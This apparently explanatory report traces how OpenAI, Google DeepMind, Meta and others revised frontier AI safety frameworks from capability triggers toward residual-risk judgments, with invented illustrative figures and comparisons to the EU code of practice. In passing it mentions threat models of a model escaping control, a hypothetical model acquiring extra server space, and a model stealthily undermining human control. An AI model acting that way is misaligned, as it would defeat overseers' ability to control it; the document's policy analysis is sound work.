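# Why frontier AI developers moved from capability triggers to risk judgments in 2025

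## Capability triggers and risk judgments: the two kinds of rule

A frontier AI developer is a company that builds general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of what such models can do. These companies have been publishing safety frameworks, which are policies on when severe risks from a model require safeguards, a delay or a halt. Such risks include a small group producing a pathogen with a model's help, a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, and a model escaping its developer's control. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, and OpenAI followed that December. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) announced Google DeepMind's in May 2024. That same month, sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish frameworks. By December 2025, twelve companies had published one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety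 Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that works on testing AI models for dangerous abilities.

The early frameworks relied mainly on capability triggers, which require a developer to have a particular safeguard in place if a model has a particular capability. In 2025 several developers rewrote their frameworks so that the final decision rested on a risk judgment, meaning a decision on whether the likelihood and severity of harm are acceptable given the safeguards and circumstances. The change was partial, since most developers kept their triggers and added the risk judgment as a later step, and OpenAI had used risk levels since the first version of its framework. Proposed explanations include new rules in the EU and US states, criticism from risk-management researchers, models that reached the triggers, triggers that nobody could measure, and developers' wish for more flexibility. Weighing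 these explanations requires a clear idea of how the two kinds of rule differ.

### How an if-then commitment works

The first kind of rule is usually called an if-then commitment. As the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes it, a developer whose model has capability X must have safeguards Y in place. If Y is not ready, the developer delays deployment, or even development, until it is.

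A developer starts with a threat model, which is an account of how a harm would come about. Carnegie's worked example concerns chemical and biological weapons. Few people have the expertise to make such a weapon, and very few of them want to. If an AI model could stand in for an expert adviser, anyone with access to it would have that expertise, including people who want to make a weapon.

The developer then has to turn this scenario into a capability level. In the example, the attacker has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep training in the field. A model reaches the level if its advice would give that person a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. Carnegie suggests that "substantial" should mean more than 10 percent.

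The most direct way to test whether a model has reached this threshold would be to recruit such people, give some of them the model and count how many succeed in building a weapon, but nobody can run that experiment. One substitute is a laboratory trial with a harmless pathogen that poses similar practical difficulties, but these trials are slow and expensive. Most evaluations are much simpler. The tester asks the model questions about biology or chemistry, and if it does worse than a person working without a leading model, the tester concludes that it would be a poor substitute for an expert. This is called a rule-out, because a model that fails an easy test is unlikely to manage the hard task, while the developer learns little from a pass.

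A model can also improve between tests, so Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) included a buffer. Anthropic committed to testing its models every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute (roughly, the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods). It designed the tests to give a warning while a model was still about a sixfold increase short of the danger point. If that estimate was right, a model that just missed the warning level could have its effective compute increased fourfold before the next test and still be below the danger point.

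Once a model reaches the trigger, the developer must have the safeguards in place. In Carnegie's example, the developer may release the model only in ways that prevent a determined attacker from getting weapons advice from it. The developer must also store the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, where terrorists are very unlikely to get them, because anyone who has the weights can train the model to stop refusing such requests.

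The last part of a capability trigger rule is a delay if safeguards aren't ready. Without it, the rule would only list work to be done. In 2023 Anthropic committed to pause training or hold back a release whenever its ability to build models outran its ability to meet the safety requirements. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* had a softer version in 2024. If safeguards were late, the company would put the model on hold "or implement additional protocols", such as more precise tests.

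Part of the appeal of capability triggers was political. People who thought dangerous models were a year away and people who thought they would never arrive could sign the same commitment without agreeing on a probability, because the second group would expect it to cost little more than the price of some tests.

### Why developers used capability as a stand-in for risk

Specialists distinguish capability from risk. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, define risk as the likelihood of harm combined with its severity, and call capability an "imperfect proxy" for it. Capability leaves out how many people would attempt an attack, how able and willing they are, and how well society has prepared. For example, if every supplier of synthetic DNA screened its customers properly, a model that gives expert advice might be of little use to an amateur. Pistillo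 (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies ‘Plus’*, likewise describes safety frameworks as using capability levels in place of risk. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own association, calls capability an "indirect proxy" in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025).

Developers used capability triggers because they could test a model's capabilities before release, on their own servers and for as long as they liked. The likelihood of harm, however, depends on facts outside the company. In aviation, the US regulator's limit for failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing is one in a billion per flight-hour. Manufacturers can compare an estimate with that limit because engineers have good data and understand how aircraft fail. AI has little incident data, and the events that matter most are rare and severe, which makes them the hardest to estimate even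 in well-studied industries. Koessler and colleagues point out that the relevant knowledge is also split between companies, which know what their models can do and how people use them, and governments, which hold the intelligence on would-be attackers.

A risk estimate that nobody can check is also easy to skew, and a company with a finished model and a launch date has a strong incentive to skew it. Test results can be skewed too, but less easily.

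Companies mostly set their capability triggers by asking whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm, with little attention to how likely that harm was. Koessler and colleagues observe that this can make triggers too strict, since attackers may have no access to the model or defences may have improved. Triggers can also be too lenient. A modest ability available to many people may do more damage than an impressive one that hardly anybody wants to misuse, and a trigger based on ability alone would miss it.

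### Inherent risk and residual risk

A capability trigger concerns inherent risk, the risk that a model would pose without safeguards. Anthropic said explicitly in 2023 that its first serious tier, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), would describe a model's underlying knowledge and abilities, whether or not its training made it refuse to use them. It reasoned that a thief with the weights could almost certainly undo the refusals for less than 1 percent of the model's training cost. Google DeepMind used the same idea in its Critical Capability Levels, which it defined as the levels at which a model may pose heightened risk "absent mitigation measures".

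Developers also considered residual risk, the risk that remains with safeguards in place, from the beginning. Before releasing an ASL-3 model, Anthropic would have world-class experts attack the system users would get, including its refusal training and misuse detection, and would release it only if they failed to extract seriously dangerous help. OpenAI scored each model before and after safeguards and would deploy only those with a post-safeguard score of "medium" or lower, as METR quoted in the March 2025 edition of its survey.

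Developers already recognized residual risk before 2025, but they handled it differently that year. Anthropic's 2023 standard for an ASL-3 release was that thorough testing should find no risk of catastrophe. That standard did not require the company to say how much risk would be too much, as a developer must when it makes a risk judgment.

A rule with a number in it is not necessarily a risk judgment. *Responsible Scaling*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), applies a numerical threshold to risk before mitigation. Under that scheme, a company might place a model in a higher safety tier if its risk without safeguards exceeded one in ten thousand a year. The figure would be an estimate of risk, but the company would use it as a trigger to decide when stronger safeguards are due.

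### The risk judgment as a calculation

For misuse by outsiders, the reasoning behind a risk judgment comes down to one multiplication:

added harm per year = attempts per year × uplift in success × share of attempts that get past safeguards × severity

Uplift is the extra ability to cause harm that a person gains from using the model, measured here as the increase in the chance that an attempt succeeds. The sum covers only harm that would not have happened without the model.

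Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 groups a year attempt a certain kind of attack. Without the model, 0.1 percent of them succeed, or one every ten years. With the model's full help, 0.3 percent would succeed. The uplift is 0.2 percentage points, so the inherent risk, meaning the added risk without safeguards, is 100 × 0.002 = 0.2 extra successful attacks a year, or one every five years. If safeguards stop 95 percent of attempts to get help from the model, the remaining risk is 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01 extra successful attacks a year, or one a century. If they stop only 80 percent, it is 0.04 a year, or one every twenty-five years.

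Multiplying the expected number of attacks a year by the severity of each attack gives the expected harm. If each attack kills 5,000 people, the three cases come to 1,000, 50 and 200 expected deaths a year. The 5,000 figure is also invented, though Anthropic's 2023 definition of a catastrophe does start at thousands of deaths.

| Share of attempts stopped (invented) | Extra attacks per year | Capability trigger | Against an invented tolerance of 0.02 a year |
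|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | Reached | Unacceptable |
| 80% | 0.04 | Reached | Unacceptable |
| 95% | 0.01 | Reached | Acceptable |

A developer applying a capability trigger looks at one factor in the calculation, the rise from 0.1 to 0.3 percent, and asks whether it is big enough to count. If it is, the model has reached the trigger, whether its safeguards are good or mediocre. The trigger alone does not distinguish the 0.01 case from the 0.04 case. The "then" half of the commitment might, but only if the developer has written down how well the safeguards must work. Both systems would meet a requirement to have misuse filters, and both might well fail a requirement that expert attackers get nothing.

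The risk judgment separates the two cases, but someone has to set a limit before 0.04 can be called acceptable or unacceptable. With a limit of 0.02 a year, only the better safeguards pass. With a limit of 0.05 both pass, and with 0.005 neither does. Such limits, and other stated conditions under which a risk counts as acceptable, are called risk acceptance criteria. Some industries have had them for decades. British nuclear regulators, for example, treat a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in ten thousand and broadly acceptable below one in a million. METR noted in March 2025 that there was no consensus on an acceptable level for AI.

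The calculation is also much less reliable than it looks. Nobody knows the number of attempts. If it were 10 or 1,000 instead of 100, the answer with good safeguards would be 0.001 or 0.1, a hundredfold range with values on both sides of every tolerance above, while the capability trigger would stay the same. Multiplying averages also assumes that the factors are unrelated. The people who get past the safeguards are probably more capable than the rest, and if the model helps them more than it helps others, 0.01 is too low. The choice of units can also mislead, because "the model triples the success rate" and "the model adds a fifth of a percentage point" describe the same fact. Koessler and colleagues recommend stating the increase in absolute terms because 5 percent more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5 percent more from sharks.

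What the increase should be measured against is a further difficulty, especially when competitors' models already offer similar help (the question of marginal risk).

Actual frameworks mixed the two kinds of rule. Anthropic's 2023 misuse trigger was a substantial increase in the risk of catastrophe compared with search engines and textbooks, so applying it required a judgment about risk. One of Google DeepMind's 2024 levels of deployment safeguards aimed to keep incidents below a number fixed in advance, based on a safety case, which is a structured argument that a model is acceptably safe in a given use. This is the last step of the calculation above, and it appeared a year before the shift.

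### Three tests for a proposed cause

Because traces of risk judgment go back to 2023, it is hard to show that a plausible cause of the 2025 wording was the actual one. Three tests help determine whether it was.

The simplest test of a proposed cause is whether it came first. A law that took effect after a developer rewrote its framework cannot have compelled the rewrite, but it may have influenced it, because companies read drafts. The relevant date is therefore when the developer could first have seen the text or anticipated the problem.

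The second test is to compare wording. If a developer took an idea from a regulator or a critic, some of the source's terms or structure should appear in the new framework but not in the old one. An unusual term or a distinctive sequence of steps is better evidence of borrowing than common vocabulary. For example, a developer that wrote of residual risk in 2025 could have taken the phrase from any textbook on risk management, or from the Seoul commitments of May 2024, in which the signatories agreed to go ahead with a model only if they judged that "residual risks would stay below the thresholds".

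Comparison is the most powerful of the three and the hardest to carry out. If a cause matters, developers exposed to it should have changed more than developers who were not. But there are only twelve frameworks to compare, and companies that sell worldwide are exposed to most of the candidate causes at once. Developers also copy each other, so one that no regulator had acted on might still have changed its wording because a rival had. In 2023 Anthropic thanked ARC Evals, which later became METR, for helping to shape its framework. In 2024 Google DeepMind cited Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies in the first footnote of its own framework and also thanked METR.

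## What the frameworks said before and after

OpenAI and Google DeepMind each published a framework before 2025 and rewrote it in 2025, so their texts allow the clearest comparison. (Anthropic made its largest change in 2026.) By the end of 2025 both companies had a two-step rule: a capability trigger, then a judgment about the risk left after safeguards. They had started from different points. OpenAI had used the word "risk" from the beginning, though mostly to mean something closer to capability.

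### OpenAI's risk levels in 2023

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, dated 18 December 2023, listed four categories of risk to track: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. OpenAI planned to grade each model low, medium, high or critical in every category.

In the CBRN category, a "low" model was about as useful to an attacker as a textbook or a search engine. A "medium" model gave experts meaningful help. A "high" model enabled someone with basic training, such as an introductory undergraduate biology course, to create a CBRN threat, or enabled an expert to develop a novel one. A "critical" model enabled an expert to develop a novel and highly dangerous threat, enabled anyone to create a known one, or could carry out the whole production process without human help.

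All four grades describe what a model can do. They leave out how many people would attempt an attack and how often they would succeed. OpenAI did consider factors outside the model when it set the grades, putting help with novel threats at "high" partly because defences such as vaccines are much weaker against them. But to apply the grades, an evaluator only needed to know the model's abilities.

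OpenAI planned to grade every model twice. Evaluators would first test the model without safeguards, including versions trained specifically for misuse, and then run the same evaluations with safeguards in place. In an illustrative scorecard, OpenAI described a hypothetical model whose autonomy grade fell from medium to low because it could buy itself extra server space before safeguards but not after.

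If a model was graded "high" before safeguards, OpenAI had to harden its security against theft of the model. OpenAI could release a model only if its grade after safeguards was "medium" or below, and could continue developing it only if that grade was "high" or below.

Rerunning the same tests is a reasonable way to check whether a model has learned to refuse dangerous requests, but it works badly for safeguards that don't change the model's answers. Suppose a model reaches "high" in biology and OpenAI offers it only to a few vetted laboratories. The risk drops because those laboratories are unlikely to build a weapon, but the model answers the test questions as before and gets the same grade. The same is true of monitoring that catches a malicious user after a few conversations. OpenAI mentioned release to trusted parties as a possible safeguard, so it presumably expected somebody to take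 it into account, but the only grading method it gave was to test what evaluators could get out of the model.

### OpenAI's version 2

OpenAI (2025) described the "medium" rule as current on 7 February 2025, in an update on its voluntary commitments for the AI summit in Paris. The company replaced the rule on 15 April.

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced the four risk levels with two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if its capabilities "significantly increase existing risk vectors for severe harm", and Critical if they create a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. Severe harm means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

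OpenAI also changed some of its thresholds. For biological and chemical weapons, a model now reaches High if it gives a "novice", meaning anyone with a basic technical background, meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. One of the two criteria in the old "high" definition was similar. The other covered models that help an expert develop any novel threat, which now counts only at Critical and only if the threat is highly dangerous. OpenAI also dropped the Critical criterion for models that let anyone create a known threat.

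In cybersecurity, one change went the other way. In 2023, a model could reach Critical by producing working exploits for previously unknown flaws "across all software projects". In 2025, producing them for many well-defended critical systems was enough, which is easier. AI self-improvement is now its own category. High means the equivalent of giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, and Critical means fully automated AI research. One sign of Critical would be a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

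OpenAI now uses two reports to decide whether to release a model. It first runs automated tests on the model, with scores set in advance that suggest a model may have reached a threshold. Staff compile the results into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel of company leaders. The panel decides whether the model has reached the threshold, and it can ask for deeper work first, such as laboratory studies or attempts by human experts to misuse the model. Test scores inform this decision, which OpenAI calls a "holistic judgment", but do not determine it.

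If the model is at High, staff work through how the harm could occur in the planned release. For each way, they choose a safeguard, a method of measuring its effectiveness, and the level it has to meet. They put this in a Safeguards Report, along with an assessment of the residual risk and any notable limitations in the evidence.

The panel then must decide whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It considers the model's capability, the threat model, the evidence on the safeguards, and the baseline risk from other companies' models. It can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards too weak and propose stronger ones or a different kind of release. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

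This process can accommodate the vetted laboratories. OpenAI lists three arguments that a Safeguards Report might include about malicious users: they cannot get the dangerous help out of the model, monitoring will stop them before they cause unacceptable harm, or the people with access are not the kind who would try. Only the first would reliably change the results if the capability tests were repeated. OpenAI acknowledged this in its change log, writing that "reducing risk generally does not require reducing capability".

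For Critical models, by contrast, OpenAI had not yet specified what safeguards would be good enough, so it committed to halt further development until it had. This is an if-then commitment of the old kind, and OpenAI could not use a residual-risk assessment to avoid the halt in the meantime.

OpenAI did not define "sufficiently" little risk as a probability or a number of expected deaths. Its announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), claimed "stronger requirements" for what the phrase meant in practice. Zach Stein-Perlman, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, published the same day, thought the new text was clearer about how evaluations and safeguards fit together. He also complained that the parts on safeguards generally gave no level of assurance, and concluded that it "isn't much of a commitment". These views are compatible, because OpenAI had added a good deal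 of procedure, including what staff must document and who must review it, without setting a limit on risk. It had committed to estimate the risk after safeguards, but not to a tolerance to compare it with, as in the earlier calculation.

### Why OpenAI dropped "low" and "medium"

OpenAI said in the same change log that it was removing the terms "low" and "medium" because they "were not operationally involved" in its work, although "medium" had been the ceiling for release.

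OpenAI's scale had four levels, low, medium, high and critical. Its obligations changed between medium and high, and again between high and critical, but its release rule treated low and medium models the same. "Medium or below" therefore meant the same as "not high or critical". By OpenAI's account in April 2025, even without safeguards its most advanced models were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas like biology or cybersecurity, so it had not needed safeguards to bring a dangerous model down to medium.

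The lower grades had a purpose in 2023, when OpenAI wrote that watching gradations of risk would help it "get in front of escalating threats". Version 2 partly serves that purpose by committing OpenAI to start work on safeguards once a model appears likely to cross a threshold, before any formal finding that it has.

More importantly, OpenAI dropped the requirement tied to the word "medium". Under the 2023 rule, safeguards had to bring a "high" model down to "medium" before OpenAI could release it. The 2025 rule keeps a model at High once it reaches that level, however good its safeguards are, but allows OpenAI to release it if the panel and the leadership find the remaining risk small enough.

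### Why OpenAI only half fits the story

OpenAI used the term "risk levels" in 2023 and "capability thresholds" in 2025, the reverse of what a move from capability to risk would suggest. From the start, it had also tied release to the state of the model after safeguards, so considering residual risk was not new in 2025.

OpenAI did change the kind of evidence it requires for a release. In 2023 it required a low enough score on a set of capability tests. In 2025 it required an argument that severe harm was unlikely in a particular deployment, however capable the model was. OpenAI summarized the new approach by saying it would "evaluate the likelihood that severe harms could actually occur". It had used the 2023 scale both to describe a model and to decide whether to release it. Under the new approach, it used capability for the description and risk for the release decision.

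The labels are an unreliable guide to what the tiers describe. In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document written to meet new legal requirements in California and the EU. It sorts models into three "risk tiers", which OpenAI says "concretely describe things an AI system might be able to help someone do". OpenAI had explained its capability thresholds in nearly the same words a year earlier. Tier 2 for CBRN repeats the High threshold, including the novice and the 2021 baseline, and Tier 3 repeats Critical. Tier 1 covers models with minimal advantage over public information or minor uplift to experts, which roughly combines the old "low" and "medium" levels.

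The release rule in the companion text is explicitly based on residual risk. If that risk exceeds "acceptable risk levels", OpenAI does not deploy the model without further safeguards. The text also sets a much lower threshold for severe harm, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident.

None of this replaced the 2025 thresholds. When OpenAI released the companion text, it described the Preparedness Framework as still "the foundation" (OpenAI, 2026). In August, sixteen months after the supposed move away from capability triggers, the company reported a finding about one. It announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released.

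### Google DeepMind's CBRN trigger through four versions

Google DeepMind's framework matches the shift from capability triggers to risk judgments more closely. Its triggers originally described capabilities, and over four versions the company added risk to both the triggers and the decision that follows them. The change is easiest to follow in the CBRN trigger.

| Version | Whose ability or resources count | What the model's help must lead to |
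|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (17 May 2024), biology only | A non-expert, for known threats | More ability to cause severe harm than other means would give |
| 1.0, second trigger | An expert with a PhD or more, for novel threats | A possible incident "of high severity" |
| 2.0 (4 February 2025) | A low-resourced actor | "a substantial increase in ability to cause a mass casualty event" |
| 3.0 (22 September 2025) | Low to medium resourced actors | "additional expected harm at severe scale" |
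| 3.1 (17 April 2026) | Unchanged | Unchanged |

The first version of Google DeepMind's framework had two biological triggers, one for amateurs and one for experts. It had none for chemical, radiological or nuclear risks, which it listed as candidates for later. Version 2.0 merged the domains into a single CBRN trigger about a poorly resourced attacker who gets help with scientific protocols that have both peaceful and harmful uses. The company added a caution that it had chosen its triggers conservatively and that it was "not clear" how far they would translate into real harm.

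On 22 September 2025, version 3.0 added "additional expected harm at severe scale" to the definition. This requires a different kind of evidence, because expected harm also depends on how many attacks are attempted. In the invented example from the previous section, a model raised an attacker's chance of success from 0.1 to 0.3 percent, and each successful attack killed 5,000 people. The wording of version 2.0 concerns that rise in ability, which is the same whether one group a year attempts an attack or a hundred do. But the model adds 10 expected deaths a year with one attempt and 1,000 with a hundred.

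Read literally, the definition requires Google DeepMind to have some idea of how many people would try before it can tell whether a model has reached the trigger. It may not work that way in practice, because the definition refers to uplift "in reference scenarios". The company could fix the number and type of attackers when it writes the scenarios, then test only the model. The framework doesn't set out the scenarios, so it is hard to know how much of the old ability test remains in the new definition. It also doesn't state how large the additional harm has to be. "Substantial increase" was vague, but it at least required more than a small increase.

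The new wording also went against the trend for biological risks. Four months earlier, the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) had described developers as converging on "non-expert uplift". A model meets this threshold when it meaningfully reduces the expertise, resources or time that a low-skilled attacker needs. OpenAI's High threshold and Google DeepMind's version 2.0 both fit this description. The Forum considered a threshold defined by likelihood and severity the more direct measure of risk, but "difficult to implement reliably".

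Google DeepMind made a similar change to its cyber trigger. In version 2.0, a model reached the cyber uplift level if it cut the cost of high-impact attacks by a factor of ten or more. In version 3.0, it reaches the level if it provides enough uplift to result in additional expected harm at severe scale. For AI research, the company replaced the example of a doubling in the pace of progress with progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates". The triggers became less numerical as the company moved towards the language of risk, which is mildly surprising because people often associate risk-based rules with quantification.

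Even the new CBRN trigger concerns inherent risk, measured against a world without generative AI. Google DeepMind designed the judgment about residual risk as a separate, later step.

### How Google DeepMind came to judge residual risk

The first version of Google DeepMind's framework listed security levels and deployment levels but left matching them to the triggers for future work. One deployment level did involve a judgment about residual risk, because a red team had to confirm that the safeguards could keep incidents within the limit described earlier.

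Google DeepMind made that rung the standard procedure for every misuse trigger in version 2.0. Staff would develop safeguards and write a safety case that considered the likelihood and consequences of misuse. A corporate governance body had to find the case adequate before general release. The new procedure dropped the incident target. But the framework already required a review of the risk after safeguards in February 2025, seven months before the company wrote expected harm into its triggers.

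Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework added a summary of risk acceptance criteria. If a model has reached no capability trigger, Google DeepMind considers its severe risk acceptable, because the model should lack the abilities that a severe scenario requires. In this case, whether the risk is acceptable still depends only on the trigger.

If the model has reached a misuse trigger, the company looks at security and deployment separately. Security should meet the level recommended for that trigger, though the company keeps some discretion. For deployment, safeguards must have brought the risk to "an appropriate level proportionate to the risk". To decide this, the company says it will consider how far the safeguards have reduced the risk, how widely it will release the model, what other public models can do and how well protected they are, and how often related misuse has happened and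 how bad it was.

The deployment condition applies only when people outside the company get the model, so Google DeepMind can continue to develop a model without meeting it. The exception is models that can greatly speed up AI research. For these, the condition also covers large-scale use inside the company, because they pose dangers besides misuse by outsiders.

These criteria cover what staff should look at but, unlike the British nuclear limits, don't include a threshold to compare the result with. One consideration in deciding whether the risk has reached an appropriate level is whether safeguards have reduced it "to an acceptable level", which is close to circular. Google DeepMind was fairly open about this, and wrote that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis".

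The company applies the criteria in the safety-case review. Staff build safeguards such as refusal training, account checks and misuse monitoring, then test them and write the case. They might argue that the protected model refuses so consistently, and resists attempts to trick it so well, that it poses far less risk than the same model without safeguards. They also have to consider how likely somebody is to get around the safeguards and whether the model could become more capable after the assessment. A governance function then decides whether the case is adequate for each trigger the model has reached, based on whether the safeguards have reduced "the increase in likelihood of severe harm" to an acceptable level.

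This differs from version 2.0 in two ways. The review now covers external deployments in general, not just public releases without significant restrictions on users. The test also specifies the quantity that reviewers should judge, whereas in February they only had to find the case "adequate".

The definition of a safety case illustrates the overall change. In version 2.0, a footnote defined it as showing that the company had "minimised" severe risks to an appropriate level. Version 3.0 replaced "minimised" with "reduced". Version 3.1 moved the definition to a glossary and changed the standard to "an acceptable level".

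### Named risk stages and lower triggers in 2026

In version 3.1 of its framework, dated 17 April 2026, Google DeepMind divided the process into five stages: risk identification, inherent risk assessment, risk mitigation, residual risk assessment, and risk acceptance determination. Risk managers in almost any industry would recognize this sequence, and some of its terms also appear in the new laws.

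Google DeepMind changed the framework's headings more than its contents, mostly putting the capability thresholds inside a risk assessment rather than replacing them. For the inherent risk assessment, staff test how close the model is to a capability trigger, as they have since 2024. The residual risk assessment covers nearly the same considerations as a safety case did in version 3.0. The newsletter analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* still describes the framework as built around Critical Capability Levels, which seems right.

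In version 3.1, the company also removed the words "for example" from its rule for accepting risk. Version 3.0 had introduced the conditions for an acceptable risk with "if, for example", which left open that unlisted conditions might also suffice.

The main addition is a lower set of triggers, called Tracked Capability Levels, for models that could contribute to significant but not severe harm. The CBRN level applies to a model whose uplift creates a "material risk" of attacks that cause harm on that scale. Another level applies to a model that understands its own situation well enough, and can act stealthily enough, that the company can't rule out the model seriously undermining human control. Google DeepMind had included the idea behind the second level in earlier versions as an exploratory Critical Capability Level, and version 3.0 set no explicit acceptance criteria for it.

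A model that reaches one of the lower triggers needs only a residual risk assessment, while a model that reaches a Critical Capability Level also needs a safety case. So fourteen months after the company first made safety-case review routine, it was using more capability triggers to decide which models should get a risk judgment.

### Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA and xAI

Several companies that were later to publish their first frameworks used the language of risk from the start. Meta released its Frontier AI Framework in the first week of February 2025, just before the Paris summit. In *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* (2025), the Center for AI Policy welcomed Meta's acceptance that some models may be too dangerous to release, a notable concession from a company that had heavily promoted open-source AI. It also noted that Meta had already promised in Seoul to identify thresholds for "intolerable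 risk", so the timing was not entirely Meta's choice.

The successor, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2*, is phrased around outcomes. Meta starts with a catastrophic outcome and works backwards to threat scenarios that could produce it, with attackers ranging from unskilled individuals to states. It then assesses how much a model would contribute to carrying out one of those scenarios. If a model reaches the "critical risk threshold" and Meta cannot mitigate the risk, the company applies the measures it has set for that case.

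Despite the name, Meta defines its weapons thresholds by how much uplift a model provides. Uplift is one factor in a risk estimate, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had been testing that factor under the name of capability. Meta's approach adds an explicit link from each threshold to a harm. By including the words "cannot be mitigated", Meta also makes safeguards part of the decision, much as the other two companies do in their second step.

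Microsoft, NVIDIA and xAI also had frameworks by the end of 2025. xAI titled its document a Risk Management Framework and NVIDIA chose Frontier AI Risk Assessment, while Microsoft used the more neutral Frontier Governance Framework. As with OpenAI's "risk levels", these titles are weak evidence of what the frameworks contain. METR includes all three in its survey of twelve frameworks and lists capability thresholds first among the common elements.

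### Triggers and risk judgments compared

The companies whose wording can be followed most closely kept their triggers, sometimes under new names, and made the risk judgment behind those triggers more explicit.

| Developer | Text and date | Capability trigger | Risk judgment after safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Beta, 18 December 2023 | Yes, under the name "risk levels" | Partial: a second grade from the same capability tests |
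| OpenAI | Version 2, 15 April 2025 | Kept: High and Critical | Added: safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" severe harm |
| OpenAI | Companion text, 28 May 2026 | Kept, under the name "risk tiers" | Kept: residual risk within "acceptable levels" |
| Google DeepMind | 1.0, 17 May 2024 | Yes | Partial: an incident target at one deployment level |
| Google DeepMind | 2.0, 4 February 2025 | Kept | Added: safety-case review before general release |
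| Google DeepMind | 3.0, 22 September 2025 | Kept: CBRN and cyber redefined by expected harm | Expanded: acceptance criteria and wider review |
| Google DeepMind | 3.1, 17 April 2026 | Kept: lower triggers added | Kept: now a separate stage |
| Meta | Version 2, successor to the February 2025 text | Yes: uplift towards a threat scenario | Partial: the response depends on whether Meta can mitigate the risk |

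## The EU code of practice and US state laws

The European Union, California and New York were all writing rules for frontier AI in 2025 while OpenAI and Google DeepMind were rewriting their frameworks, so regulation is an obvious possible cause of the new wording. But some of the wording comes from promises the companies made to governments in May 2024.

### The Seoul commitments

At the Seoul summit on 21 May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. The framework would set thresholds at which a severe risk became intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and explain how the company had chosen them. The company would develop or deploy a model only if it expected the risk remaining after safeguards to stay below those thresholds.

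"Intolerable" describes a risk, but the companies could still define their thresholds by a model's capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting where people would use the model. A company with a capability trigger could keep it and describe it as the point at which the risk would be intolerable without safeguards.

The commitments came early enough to have influenced every text of 2025. Because of the Paris deadline, several appeared together in the first week of February, when Google DeepMind and Meta published frameworks and OpenAI reported on its progress.

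OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all signed the same commitments but wrote quite different frameworks. Anthropic, for example, published a new version of its framework in October 2024 that still relied on capability triggers. The commitments probably explain the number of frameworks, and perhaps why they tend to mention the risk that remains after safeguards, but they left each company to choose which kind of rule would decide a release.

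### Systemic risk and the drafting of the code

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, was the first binding text relevant to these frameworks. It places special duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". This is a risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, with large effects on public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

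Article 55 of the Act requires companies with such models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, but it doesn't specify how much risk is too much. The European Commission left the details to a code of practice, a voluntary document companies can follow to show they comply with the Act.

The European Commission appointed independent experts to write the code of practice. They produced three drafts, in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the Commission published the final text on 10 July 2025. The Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) mentions workshops with the companies that the code would cover. According to the chairs' statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the experts took feedback from those companies over several rounds and expected the safety chapter to apply to only about 5 to 15 of them.

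Google, OpenAI and the other developers could read each draft of the code as it appeared and try to change it. The code might therefore have influenced a framework before the final version was published, and a phrase that appears in both could have originated in either.

### How the code decides whether a risk is acceptable

The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out a four-step process. A company identifies the systemic risks from its model, analyses each one, determines whether the risks are acceptable and, if they are not, adds safeguards and starts again. It must complete this process at least once before putting the model on the EU market.

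The list always includes four risks: CBRN weapons, cyber offence, loss of human control over a model, and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour. The company also looks for other risks, and develops scenarios for how each could lead to harm.

For this analysis, the company has to gather information that doesn't depend on the model, such as records of past incidents and the abilities of competing models. It then runs evaluations, models the risk, and estimates the probability and severity of harm. The estimate can be a number, a rating such as "moderate", or a pair of judgments such as "probability: unlikely" and "impact: high". AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* presents this as the main advance on company practice. According to the article, companies typically compare test results with capability thresholds without estimating the actual risk.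 That is slightly unfair to OpenAI and Google DeepMind, whose frameworks included some review of risk after safeguards before July 2025, though neither company had committed to estimating probability and severity for every risk.

Measure 4.1 requires signatories to "describe and justify" how they will determine whether the risks from a model are acceptable. For each risk, they must set tiers that "are defined in terms of model capabilities". The tiers may also account for how the model tends to behave, estimates of risk or other suitable measures. They must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than any the model has reached.

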